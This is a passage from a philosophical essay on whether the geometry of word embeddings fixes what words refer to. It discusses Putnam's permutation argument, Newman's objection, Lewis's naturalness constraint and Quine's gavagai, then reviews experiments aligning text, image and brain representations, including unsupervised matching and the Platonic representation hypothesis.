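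The oak and the orchid are both plants, so the choice between them concerns typicality, as similarity to "tiger" did, rather than membership. Two people could define "plant" very differently and still agree on which things are plants, or define it almost identically and disagree about seaweed. An embedding space trained on everyone's text combines their uses of "plant" into one vector, and if their extensions differ, it isn't obvious which one should be recoverable from that vector.

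## Can relations among vectors alone fix what words refer to?

Every known method of getting an extension out of a vector adds something to the vector, such as labelled examples or a database. There is a general argument that no method can work without such additions, because the relations among the vectors are the same whether "cat" refers to cats or to something else. It adapts an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam first presented in a 1976 lecture, published as *Realism and Reason* (1977).

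### Moving every referent at once

Imagine a world that contains only three things: a cat called Lola (a), a mat (b) and a cherry (c). Lola is on the mat. A small language for this world has the words "cat", "mat" and "on", plus logical words like "not" and "every". Now move every referent one place along, from a to b, from b to c and from c to a:

| Word | Usual interpretation | New interpretation |
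| --- | --- | --- |
| cat | {a} | {b} |
| mat | {b} | {c} |
| on | {(a, b)} | {(b, c)} |

"Cat" now applies to the mat, "mat" applies to the cherry, and "on" relates the mat to the cherry, wherever the two are. "A cat is on a mat" is therefore still true, and "A mat is on a cat" is still false. "Something is neither a cat nor a mat" was true because of the cherry, and is now true because of Lola.

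The same thing happens with any number of things and words. Let I be an interpretation, which gives each predicate F a set of things and each relation word R a set of pairs. Let π be a permutation, a one-to-one rearrangement of everything there is. Define a new interpretation I* by

I*(F) = {π(x) : x ∈ I(F)}

I*(R) = {(π(x), π(y)) : (x, y) ∈ I(R)}

Then every sentence has the same truth value under I* as under I. The proof builds up from simple sentences to complex ones:

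- x is in I(F) exactly when π(x) is in I*(F), and likewise for pairs, so the simplest claims about x match the corresponding claims about π(x).
- "Not" and "and" depend only on the truth values of the parts, which already match.
- "Some" and "every" range over all things. Since π reaches each thing exactly once, ranging over every x and ranging over every π(x) cover the same things.

The words have to be reinterpreted together. Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, are not sure that one can build such an example by changing a single word, and in the three-thing world it can't be done. If "mat" and "on" keep their usual extensions, then "a cat is on a mat" is true only if Lola is a "cat", and "there is exactly one cat" excludes the other two things, so "cat" keeps its usual extension too. Fixing "on" alone is enough, since a permutation that leaves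 the pair (a, b) unchanged must also leave c unchanged.

Putnam's original argument was longer. It starts with an ideal scientific theory that is consistent, agrees with every observation and holds that there are infinitely many things. By a theorem of logic, such a theory has a model (a mathematical structure in which all its sentences are true) of every infinite size, including the size of the actual world. Matching the members of that model one-to-one with the things in the world makes the theory come out true of the world. Putnam was arguing against the metaphysical realist, who holds that even an ideal theory might be false. He thought the argument made that claim unintelligible, but he did not conclude that words fail to refer. *Einleitung [Introduction]* (2025), a German introduction to his essays, notes that scholars dispute whether he needed such an elaborate argument, but a permutation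 is enough for the question about embeddings.

### The same truths in every possible world

Intensions carry more information than extensions, so they might be expected to block the rearrangement. They don't, because we can permute the things in each possible world separately. If F(w) is the set of things that F applies to in world w, and π_w is a permutation of the things in w, the new intension is

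F*(w) = {π_w(x) : x ∈ F(w)}

By the same proof, every sentence is true in exactly the worlds where it was true before. The sentences keep their intensions while the words in them change theirs. (Sentences about what one particular animal might have been need more care, because they follow it from world to world. They keep their truth values too if the worlds contain the same things and we use the same permutation in all of them.)

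Abbott and Hauser retell an example from Putnam's 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*. It defines two new words, cat* and mat*, by cases:

| Worlds where | cat* applies to | mat* applies to | "A cat* is on a mat*" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees | true |
| a cat is on a mat and no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats | true |
| no cat is on a mat | quarks | quarks | false |

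"A cat* is on a mat*" is true in the same worlds as "a cat is on a mat", but in our world, where there are cherries on trees, the cat*s are cherries. "On" keeps its normal meaning. This reinterpretation works only for this sentence, but Putnam's book also contains a general proof for whole languages.

Ordinary paraphrases do something similar on a small scale. As Abbott and Hauser point out, "Kim is taller than Sally" and "Sally is shorter than Kim" have the same truth conditions, although "taller" and "shorter" stand for opposite relations. In English, other sentences soon show which relation is which, but after a permutation of everything, no sentence does. Entailments don't help either, because they depend only on the worlds in which each sentence is true, and the permutation leaves those unchanged.

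### From sentences to vectors

Suppose someone trains word2vec on everything ever written in English. The argument against the strong thesis then goes like this:

1. The program computes the vectors from the text, together with settings such as the window and the random seed.
2. The text consists of the same strings whether we interpret "cat" as applying to cats or, along with every other word, in the permuted way.
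3. So all the distances and directions are the same under both interpretations.
4. Facts that are the same under both interpretations can't by themselves select one of them.

The permutation argument holds even if the text contains mistakes and lies, because a sentence that is false under the usual interpretation is also false under the permuted one. Carnap's postulate that no bachelor is married leaves a great many interpretations open. Adding a trillion sentences would rule out many of them, but it would not rule out any permutation of the right one.

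The argument depends on two assumptions, and one can resist it by rejecting either. The first is that the vectors come from text only, which is true of word2vec but not of a model that also learns from images or from people's ratings of its answers. The second is that the text is mere strings. Mandelkern and Linzen reject this in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023). They argue that a language model's input consists of strings with natural histories that connect them to their referents, and that those histories may be enough to make the output refer, however the vectors are arranged.

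Others deny that meaning requires reference. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, hold that meaning arises from conceptual role, which they define by the relationships between internal states. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises one of their reasons: people don't ground "justice", "prime number" or "quark" directly in perception either, and therefore much of their meaning must come from relations to other concepts. The permutation argument can't refute this view, because a permutation preserves all those relations. But it does show that if conceptual role is the whole of meaning, "cat" would mean the same even if it applied to cherries, provided that all the other words shifted to match. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, a paper by philosophers of language, rejects the appeal to conceptual role and argues that the outputs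 have no meaning because language models can't plausibly have the right kinds of intentions.

### Shared structure comes cheap

A defender of the strong thesis might object that the argument leaves out the geometry of the vectors. On this view, structural correspondence fixes reference, because the right interpretation is the one that maps relations among the vectors onto matching relations in the world.

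Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, traces the standard worry about fixing reference through relations alone back at least to 1928, when the mathematician Max Newman criticised Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that the right number of things can always be arranged to have any structure you like. For example, the invented vectors for "cat", "dog" and "truck" have cosines of 0.92 for "cat" and "dog", 0.60 for "dog" and "truck", and 0.25 for "cat" and "truck". Suppose we pair "cat" with the Eiffel Tower, "dog" with a teaspoon and "truck" with the Moon, and define how "close" two of these things are as the cosine of their words. The Eiffel Tower and the teaspoon are then close to degree 0.92, and the mapping preserves closeness perfectly.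 Logicians count any set of pairs, with or without numbers attached, as a relation, so this one exists as surely as any other. To say that the world contains *some* relation with the same structure as the vectors is therefore to say only that it contains at least three things.

The objection no longer applies if someone specifies the worldly relation in advance. Suppose it has to be similarity in weight, and the things are a 4 kg cat, a 20 kg dog and an 8,000 kg truck. The cat and the dog are closest in weight, then the dog and the truck, then the cat and the truck, and the cosines follow the same order. Of the six ways to pair the three words with the three things, only the usual one preserves that order. The usual pairing could have failed to do so, so finding that it does is informative.

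Arithmetic offers an even clearer example. Consider the claim that some collection of whole numbers contains 0, contains the number after each of its members, and still leaves something out. This is impossible if "after" has its usual meaning, since the collection must contain 1, 2, 3 and so on forever. But the claim is true if we reorder the numbers so that all the even ones come before the odd ones, because the even numbers are then such a collection. *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (2026) describes a similar theory. Everything this theory implies about the order of the natural numbers is true, yet no choice of its other relations makes the whole theory true of those numbers.

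Many experiments on language models escape Newman's objection because they fix the relation in advance, so they could find no match. Williams describes a 2021 study in which Abdou and colleagues compared vectors for colour terms with CIELAB, a standard map of colours, and found a modest but statistically significant match.

Even when the relation is fixed, more than one set of referents can fit the vectors. A pebble, a brick and a house also fit the order of the cosines if the relation is similarity in weight. Symmetry also allows more than one assignment. If four vectors lie at equal intervals on a line and stand for 0, 10, 20 and 30 °C, reversing the assignment preserves every distance. With thousands of words and several relations, such accidental matches and symmetries become much rarer. More relations among vectors therefore help narrow down reference, but only after something (in the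 experiments, a researcher) has picked out the relations in the world that they have to match.

### Are cats easier to refer to than cat*s?

Perhaps the world itself picks out the relations. This was the answer of the philosopher David Lewis in *Putnam's Paradox*, published in 1984. People often introduce a new word by describing its referent in words they already have. The obvious question is how the old words got their referents. One answer, which Lewis calls global descriptivism, is that the right interpretation of the whole language is whichever one makes our total theory true. Putnam's argument then implies that practically any consistent theory is true, because some interpretation will always oblige. Lewis compares this to a joke about a theorist who dismisses a counterexample as a misreading of his words, since he had intended that there be no counterexamples. He concludes that global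 descriptivism is false and that something else must constrain reference. (The proposal that a word vector refers to whatever makes best sense of all the text is global descriptivism applied to a corpus.)

His constraint is naturalness. Most classes of things are miscellaneous, and in the words Abbott and Hauser quote, "only an elite minority are carved at the joints". Cats are much more eligible as the referent of "cat" than cat*s are, because cats objectively resemble one another, whereas cat*s are cherries in one world and quarks in another. The same constraint rules out the relation that makes the Eiffel Tower close to the teaspoon, because only a list defines that relation.

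If Lewis is right, a model trained only on text might refer to cats without any contact with them, because its vectors would fit the natural classes much better than they fit anything else. This is the best case for reference from geometry, but reference would also depend on the naturalness of the classes, not on the vectors alone. The approach is less promising for words like "weed" and "Monday", whose extensions have little in common apart from people's attitudes and habits. Lewis treats eligibility as a matter of degree and accepts that some indeterminacy remains.

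Putnam had a reply to any such constraint. In 1977 he wrote that a causal theory of reference does not help, because how "causes" can refer to one relation is as much of a puzzle as how "cat" can refer to cats. In *Models and Reality* (1980) he described appealing to such a theory as "just adding more theory". If we add the sentence "cats cause people to say 'cat'" to our other beliefs, it stays true under a permutation that also reinterprets "cause".

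Many philosophers think this misses the point of a constraint. The causal theorist proposes that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to say it, not that the *sentence* about causes must come out true on some interpretation. Similarly, a padlock keeps a door shut whatever the word "padlock" refers to. In *Putnam's Paradox*, van Fraassen (1997) gives the example of a theory which holds that infinitely many things are water and infinitely many are not. If the world contains only finitely many water molecules, and every sample of water is a finite collection of them, the theory is false. It comes out true only if "water" is free to mean something other than water.

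The reply seems right, although Putnam could still ask why causation, rather than some permuted relation, constitutes reference. The reply allows an appeal to causes or natural classes, but neither is a relation among vectors, so it gives little support to the view that such relations alone fix what words refer to.

### Rabbits, rabbit parts and snow

W. V. Quine's argument in *Word and Object* (1960) starts from evidence rather than logic. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but pointing can't rule out "undetached rabbit part", such as an ear still on its rabbit, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also such parts. The linguist could point to an ear and then to a foot and ask whether this is the *same* gavagai. A yes would favour "rabbit", but only if the linguist has translated "same" correctly.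 If the word really means "part of the same rabbit as", a speaker talking about parts would also be expected to say yes. Quine called this the inscrutability of reference. The rival referents are always in the same place at the same time, unlike cats and cherries, and neither is as contrived as cat*. Naturalness may therefore favour whole rabbits over their parts, but less strongly than it favours cat over cat*.

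Some apparent cases of indeterminate reference disappear when we look at more of the language. Quine gave a real example from Japanese, where a phrase for counting things contains a number, a classifier (a word a little like "head" in "five head of cattle") and a noun. Either the noun applies to individual animals and the classifier goes with the number, or the noun is neutral between animals and stuff and the classifier makes it countable. Abbott and Hauser reply that evidence from elsewhere in Japanese shows that the classifier goes with the number, which settles the matter. Text contains a lot of evidence about which words belong together, so a language model could in principle make the same inference.

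In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2024, in English 2026) applies Quine's "gavagai" problem to machines. He describes an image classifier that was trained on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, and that came to treat snowy landscapes as wolves. In his view, the system faces the linguist's problem and solves it as best it can, so we shouldn't be surprised if its "wolf" designates snow. The example shows that training on pictures doesn't guarantee the right extension. But the classifier's problem is easier to solve than Quine's, because a photograph of a wolf on grass, or of snow without a wolf, would distinguish the two hypotheses, while no photograph could distinguish "wolf" from "undetached wolf part". The snow case is closer to that of the frog that snaps at bees, and it raises the question of what would make snow the wrong answer.

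McGinn, in *Difficulties with Indeterminacy*, objects that Quine's thesis presupposes determinate meanings. We can ask whether "gavagai" means rabbit or undetached rabbit part only if these are two distinct, well-defined meanings. McGinn infers that an argument about which meaning a word expresses can't support a drastic conclusion about meanings themselves. This is a good objection to anyone who uses "gavagai" to show that all meaning is formless. It doesn't affect the case against embeddings, where the premise is that cats and cherries are definite and the conclusion is only that the vectors don't determine which of them a word refers to.

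### People face the same argument

The permutation argument also applies to patterns of firing in a human brain. The relations among those patterns are the same under the original and permuted interpretations, so anyone who concludes from the argument that a language model can't refer has to explain how people can. Putnam thought that reference depends on social practices and actual physical examples as well as on what goes on inside a speaker, and people have plenty of both. The comparison shows that the argument isn't specific to machines, but it doesn't show that internal relations are enough to fix reference for people or machines.

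van Fraassen thinks that speakers need no special link between words and world to escape the argument. Either we can describe the things in the world or we can't. If we can't, we can't specify a permuted interpretation in the first place. If we can, we can also reject it, because any interpretation of our own language that doesn't assign the set of cats to "cat" is simply wrong. He compares the choice of an interpretation to the choice of a North Pole. A perfect mathematical sphere has infinitely many possible coordinate systems, but nobody can pick one without some independent way to identify a point. On the Earth we can do it, because we can identify places.

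He adds that this reply works only for one's own language. Anthropologists who have only recordings of an unknown language can't determine a unique translation. To a researcher studying a model's vectors, the one labelled "cat" seems easy to interpret because the label is a word of English, which the researcher already speaks. Without the labels, the researcher would have only points and distances, much like the anthropologists with their recordings. Whether one could recover the labels by matching the space with images or brain activity is an experimental question. The reply therefore defends our use of "cat", and perhaps the model's printed word, but not the claim that the geometry determines a referent.

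### Correspondences that a system exploits

Philosophers of mind who explain representation by structural correspondence know that such correspondences are easy to find. Williams reports broad agreement that the system must also exploit the correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, similarly distinguishes potential representation, which any similarity provides, from actual representation, which needs an agent or a causal mechanism to pick out the relevant similarity.

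Place cells in a rat's hippocampus are the best-known example. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for adjacent places have strong connections with each other. In several models of how rats plan routes, the brain runs through this network while the rat stands still and uses the strength of the connections to find the shortest way to a goal. The better the connections match the layout of the places, the better the route. That is why the cells could represent places and not some other set of things with the same structure.

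Williams sets two conditions for exploitation. The first, causal sensitivity, requires later processing to depend on the internal relation. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and some mapping will match these differences in colour with something in the environment, but no process in the brain responds to them. The second, success relevance, requires the system to do better *because* the internal relation matches the external one. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the brain uses the distances between its patterns, their match with the asteroids doesn't affect how well the frog feeds itself. A close fit is therefore not enough. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) makes the same point about the search for the neural basis of experience, where the best-fitting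 structure in the brain may not be one that the brain can exploit.

There is some evidence that language models meet the first condition. In a 2024 study, Jack Merullo and colleagues found that a model answered "What is the capital of Poland?" with "Warsaw" when a particular vector was added in certain layers, and with "Poland" when it wasn't. Adding the same vector when the model was about to produce "China" or "Somalia" could change the answer to "Beijing" or "Mogadishu". The intervention often made the right city more probable without changing the answer, and in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect. Williams speculates that the model may work out the offset from France to Paris in the question's worked example and apply it to Poland.

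Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, makes a more general claim about attention, the operation by which a transformer lets one token's vector affect another's. For two tokens with vectors x and y, an attention head computes a score of roughly the form

(Qx) · (Ky)

where Q and K are matrices that the head has learned. The higher the score, the more the second token contributes to the new vector for the first. The network thus computes a relation between two vectors and acts on the result. In Mallory's view, this makes content that was implicit in the distances between embeddings available to the rest of the computation. Older recurrent networks, which compress the text so far into a single vector, have no operation that compares embeddings. Nor does word2vec compare two word vectors during training. By this standard, the nearness of "cat" to "dog" in word2vec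 is something that engineers exploit but the program does not.

Attention does not compare vectors by cosine similarity, because each head's Q and K can stretch the space in their own way. This is an advantage, since attention scores stay the same if we change the embeddings' coordinates and adjust Q and K to compensate, even though the cosines may change. But Mallory's point shows only that a network is causally sensitive to relations between vectors. It can act on such a relation whether the relation corresponds to something about animals or about the word "cat".

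A version of Newman's problem also affects the evidence for causal sensitivity. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) draws on a proof that almost any large enough network that solves a task implements *every* algorithm for it, if there are no limits on how researchers translate between the network's states and an algorithm's steps. Merullo's result isn't trivial in this way, because it used a simple translation, a single vector that worked for many countries. Here too, somebody has to restrict the permitted mappings in advance.

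### Can a text-only model exploit facts about the world?

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers on separate islands who talk by undersea telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers itself. Its replies may seem sensible, but it has never encountered a coconut and has no way to connect the signal for "coconut" with one.

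Williams argues that the octopus's problem comes back in another form even if its internal states correspond structurally to the world, mirroring the relations among coconuts, trees and beaches. He calls this the text-boundedness challenge. The octopus's tasks involve only signals, just as a text-only model's tasks involve only text. If a system's tasks limit what it can represent, such a model would seem limited to representing text. For example, its vectors might match the colours only as a side effect, because the model exploits a correspondence with the statistics of colour *words*, and those statistics happen to correspond to the colours.

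Williams starts by asking what a model's task is. Suppose that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, hardly anyone hears about it, and the model still answers "Warsaw". That answer is wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict the most likely next word. To decide between these descriptions, Williams adopts the philosopher Nicholas Shea's idea that a system's task is to produce the kind of outcome that reinforced its behaviour in the past. The frog's habit of snapping persisted because what it caught was usually nutritious, so catching something inedible is a failure.

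Training on next-word prediction reinforces probable continuations, whether or not they are true. Many models then go through further training in which people rate their answers. If the raters favour answers for being true, truth helps shape the model's behaviour, and giving true answers can be one of its tasks. Its success at naming the capital of Poland then depends on which city is the capital. This also rules out the permuted interpretations, because raters approved of "Warsaw" on account of facts about Warsaw, not about whatever a permutation would put in its place. But this argument relies on facts about raters and cities as well as the relations among the vectors.

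A model without that further training might still represent the world as a means of predicting text. To continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the actual capitals and then introduce likely mistakes. Or it might rely directly on which city names tend to appear with which country names. The two kinds of structure differ where the best-known city isn't the capital, as with Sydney in Australia and Lagos in Nigeria. Williams proposes an experiment that uses this difference, in which researchers would adjust the vectors at some layer to match the real capitals more closely, then adjust them instead to match the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves performance more. They would judge a model trained only on prediction by how well it predicts probable words, and one that raters have trained to be truthful by how well it gives correct answers.

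*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues more directly that neural networks predict new data so well that it would be a miracle if their internal states did not correspond to entities in the world. This argument overlooks the rival hypothesis that the proposed experiment is meant to test, which is that a model has captured only the statistics of words. Such a model would also predict new text well, so its success can be explained without assuming that its internal states correspond to entities in the world.

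In the closest existing experiment, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from the activations of two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then pushed the activations towards or away from the values that the probe associated with the city's true position. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the country a city is in, and pushing them closer helped slightly. Williams has two reservations. Both models had learned only to predict text, so by his standard the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were, not whether they were true. They also altered only the match with real geography, so nobody knows whether altering the match with word statistics would have had a larger effect.

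## Does agreement between text, image and brain representations settle reference?

A language model learns from text, and an image model learns from photographs. If their embedding spaces have the same layout, the most likely explanation is that both layouts come from the things people write about and photograph. Experiments that compare such spaces provide the best empirical evidence that the geometry of an embedding space is connected to things in the world. Nobody designs an image space to match a text space, so the two could fail to match. Newman's objection that some matching relation always exists therefore doesn't apply.

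### Comparing spaces that share no dimensions

Researchers usually compare a text space with an image space using representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. They choose items that have a vector in both spaces. For example, a cat could be represented by the vector for the word "cat" in the text space and by the average vector of many cat photographs in the image space. They measure the similarity between every pair of items within each space, then compute the rank correlation between the two lists of similarities.

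With invented figures for three concepts, the lists might be:

| Pair | Text | Images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cat, dog | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| dog, truck | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| cat, truck | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The correlation is 1 because both columns rank the pairs in the same order. But three words can be paired with three sets of photographs in only six ways, each giving a different order, so a random pairing would produce a perfect correlation one time in six. With ten concepts, there are 45 similarities and over 3.6 million pairings, so a high correlation is much more informative.

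Abdou and colleagues compared colour terms with a map of colours and found a modest match. Like Cowley and colleagues, they fixed the pairing in advance, so the match doesn't show that the right pairing fits best. If hues were equally spaced around a circle, turning the circle by one step would preserve every distance and pair "red" with orange.

Researchers have also compared word vectors with brain recordings. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, a philosophical survey of this work, describe a study in which Taiqi He and colleagues recorded electrical responses to each word while people listened to stories. The similarities among the responses had an average correlation of 0.057 with the similarities among static word vectors, and 0.086 with those among contextual ones. Such recordings are noisy, so the true agreement may be higher, but one could hardly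 use correlations this small to identify which word a response belongs to. Ariel Goldstein and colleagues had more success by fitting a linear map between a language model's vectors and activity in a language area of the brain. The map predicted activity for words they had left out, but they had fitted it on about 90 per cent of the words, so it relied on many known pairs of vectors and brain responses.

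### Four corners of a rectangle

Unsupervised alignment starts without a pairing and tries to recover it from the distances alone. It looks for the pairing π that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ (text distance between i and j − image distance between π(i) and π(j))²

Suppose that both spaces put "cat" at (0, 0), "dog" at (0, 3), "car" at (4, 0) and "truck" at (4, 3). These are the corners of a rectangle, with the animals on one side and the vehicles on the other. Of the 24 ways to pair the words with the pictures, four preserve every distance:

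| | "cat" | "dog" | "car" | "truck" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | cats | dogs | cars | trucks |
| Flipped top to bottom | dogs | cats | trucks | cars |
| Flipped left to right | cars | trucks | cats | dogs |
| Turned halfway round | trucks | cars | dogs | cats |

The sum is zero for all four pairings, although three of them mismatch every word. Nothing in the distances favours one pairing over another, so no amount of computing can identify the correct one.

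If "truck" moves to (4, 6) in both spaces, only the correct pairing still matches the distances. "Cat" and "dog" are still 3 apart and "cat" and "car" are still 4 apart, but no other pair has either distance. "Cat" must therefore be the point that belongs to both pairs, which identifies "dog" and "car" and leaves the remaining point for "truck". If "truck" moves in only one space, the four pairings still tie, because the other space is still a rectangle and looks the same after a flip.

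A single known pair would also have been enough to identify the correct pairing. Someone who knows that "cat" goes with the cat pictures can reject all three wrong pairings.

Learned spaces are never perfectly symmetrical, but they also never match each other perfectly. If the differences between the spaces are larger than the asymmetries within them, a wrong pairing can fit better than the right one, and whether this happens is an empirical question.

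### Matching words to pictures

Kaarina Aho, Brett Roads and Bradley Love simulated how children might learn words in this way, in a 2023 study that Ramidi and Scharp describe. Their program starts with some known pairs of words and images. Given two new words and two new images, it picks the pairing that best matches the new words' similarities to the known words with the new images' similarities to the known images. Guessing would be right half the time, but the program was right about 80 per cent of the time with 21 known pairs and about 90 per cent with 83. It did better when the known concepts came in the order in which children learn them than in a random order. The experiment shows that knowing what a few words refer to can help a learner work out what other words refer to, but it doesn't show how the learner works out the first ones.

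Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, matched images to text without using known pairs. They used the CIFAR-10 photographs, which come in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. For each class they averaged the vectors of its photographs and, separately, the vectors of several sentences containing its name. Then they checked all 3,628,800 ways of pairing the ten image averages with the ten text averages. A random pairing gets one class in ten right on average. With DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without labels, the best-fitting pairing was 80 per cent correct for one language model. On another set of photographs of the same ten classes, the best-fitting pairing was completely correct for a different language model. Most of the vision models they tried did better than chance.

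To average the photographs by class, however, Schnaus and colleagues first needed people to sort them. In a further experiment, they used no human sorting. A standard program grouped the image vectors into ten clusters of nearby points, the search matched the centres of the clusters with the ten class names, and every photograph took the name of its cluster. On average, 51.1 per cent of the photographs got the right name, or 37.3 per cent with the other language model, against 10 per cent by chance. The experimenters still supplied the number of clusters and ten words that correctly named what was in the pictures.

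A pairing that fits nearly as well as the best one can be mostly wrong. In one comparison of search methods, random pairings had an average mismatch of 1.81, and the best pairing, which was completely correct, had 0.32. A standard method reduced the mismatch to 0.55, about 85 per cent of the way from random to best, but only 38 per cent of its pairs were correct.

Schnaus and colleagues took subsets from collections of 100 classes, using the correct pairing to choose classes whose distances agreed well. Accuracy was high for small subsets and fell as they grew. Above 40 classes the program could no longer prove that it had found the best pairing, so some of the errors may come from the search rather than the spaces. Ramidi and Scharp also report a study by Roads and Love in which the signal for the right match grew stronger with more concepts. The two findings are compatible because extra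 concepts break symmetries, as moving the truck did, but also add finer distinctions on which the two spaces may disagree.

Some of the agreement has little to do with concepts. Schnaus and colleagues paired photographs with their captions and then shuffled a growing share of the pairs. Agreement between the two spaces fell as they shuffled more, but it also fell, from a lower starting level, when they used an untrained image network or raw pixel values. They suggest that photographs of animals tend to have similar colours, such as the green of a landscape, and that this alone puts related classes near one another. A word matched on that basis is tied to colours that accompany the animals rather than to the animals themselves, much as the classifier discussed earlier relied on snow to identify wolves.

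### Translating without a dictionary

Checking every pairing is impossible for whole vocabularies. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, explains the method that first made unsupervised translation possible, in which two networks compete:

1. One network, the generator, moves the vectors of an English space into a Spanish one, at first more or less at random.
2. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the moved vectors from real Spanish ones.
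3. The generator changes its map so that the discriminator makes more mistakes.
4. The two take turns until the discriminator can no longer tell the vectors apart.

In a 2018 study that Ramidi and Scharp describe, Guillaume Lample and colleagues then used the map to make a provisional dictionary and adjusted the map to fit it. For English–Italian and English–Spanish, the resulting word translations were as good as or better than those from methods that started with a real dictionary. Since a flipped rectangle occupies the same four points as the original, no discriminator could tell the two apart. The method's success is therefore evidence that real vocabularies are asymmetric enough to prevent such mistakes, at least for these languages.

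In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues applied a related method to whole passages. Their program, vec2vec, translates vectors from one text-embedding model's space into another's without using any passage embedded by both. According to Ramidi and Scharp, the translated vectors' cosine similarities with the correct ones reached about 0.92. That figure is hard to judge alone, because even unrelated passages have high cosines in some spaces. It is stronger evidence that Jha and colleagues could also use the translated vectors to infer facts about the original passages and partly reconstruct their text.

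These results are impressive, but they compare text spaces with one another. Matching text with images is harder. Søgaard reports that Jiaang Li and colleagues used the translation techniques to align language models with vision models and found a robust match with very little supervision.

### One model of reality

In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Texts and photographs are the shadows, and the models are supposed to recover what casts them. Ramidi and Scharp set out the reasoning behind it, which in outline is:

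1. The world is a sequence of events, some of which occur together more often than chance would predict. Pointwise mutual information, the quantity that word2vec's products approximate, measures how much more often.
2. Each event has exactly one description and one picture, and each description or picture belongs to exactly one event.
3. So descriptions occur together exactly as often as the corresponding pictures do. If cats and vets occur together twice as often as chance predicts, the mutual information is log 2, or 0.69, in both.
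4. Certain training methods make the products of vectors approximate these numbers. With enough data and large enough models, the text space and the image space will differ only by a rotation.

The second step is an idealisation, because a photograph of a street has many correct captions and nobody can photograph freedom of speech. The prediction that real models are getting closer to this ideal therefore needs evidence. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, found each item's ten nearest neighbours in a language model's embedding space and in a vision model's, and counted how many neighbours the two had in common. Stronger language models shared more neighbours with vision models.

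### Agreement in larger collections

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated this test with far more images. With 1,024 candidates, DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA shared 13.5 per cent of their ten nearest neighbours, against about 1 per cent by chance. With 15 million candidates, they shared 0.8 per cent. That is still far above chance, which is now minute, but nearly all of the two models' nearest neighbours are different.

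A small collection offers few alternatives, so if it contains only one other car, both models will match a car to that one. In a large collection, the vision model might match a photo of a car to another taken from the same angle, while the language model matches the car's caption to one about the same make. Both matches are sensible, but they reflect different ways of arranging cars.

*From Plato to Aristotle*, a 2026 theoretical paper, replies that its theorem predicts part of the drop in agreement, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection. Koepke and colleagues accept something similar. When they let the neighbourhood grow with the collection, so that it always contained 1 per cent of the items, agreement remained stable. But when the collection grew and the number of neighbours stayed at ten, two language models, or two vision models, stayed much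 more similar to each other than a language model and a vision model did, so the narrowing of the neighbourhood can't be the whole explanation.

How far agreement settles reference depends heavily on the size of the neighbourhood. One per cent of 15 million is 150,000 images, enough to include cats along with many other small furry animals. Agreement at that scale supports the claim that the vector for "cat" has something to do with animals of this sort, but it doesn't show whether the extension includes only cats or also a few of their neighbours.

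Longer captions brought the text and image spaces closer together but didn't remove the difference between them. Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for images from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and found that the improvement levelled off at between 100 and 250 words. By one measure, the rank correlation of all pairwise similarities, agreement between the text and image spaces reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the level that vision models reach with one another. The remaining difference wasn't just noise, because language models agreed closely among themselves about the finer arrangement of images within a class, and that arrangement differed from the one in vision models.

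The choice of measure also affects the result. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two ways larger models can score higher without being more alike. On some measures, even unrelated spaces score well above zero if their vectors have many dimensions relative to the number of items. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, which gives deep models more chances of a high score. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by comparing the real scores with those from shuffled pairs, most of the convergence in overall layout disappeared. The models still matched on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1 per cent, so even this local agreement is fairly coarse.

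However, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, find that the representations in newer language models continue to become more similar to those in vision models if the captions are clean and informative. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that this trend partly continued when they ranked the models by how well they predict text, but levelled off when they ranked them by tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst and colleagues agree that text and image models still match each other much less closely than two models of the same kind do.

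### Dragons, and a common source

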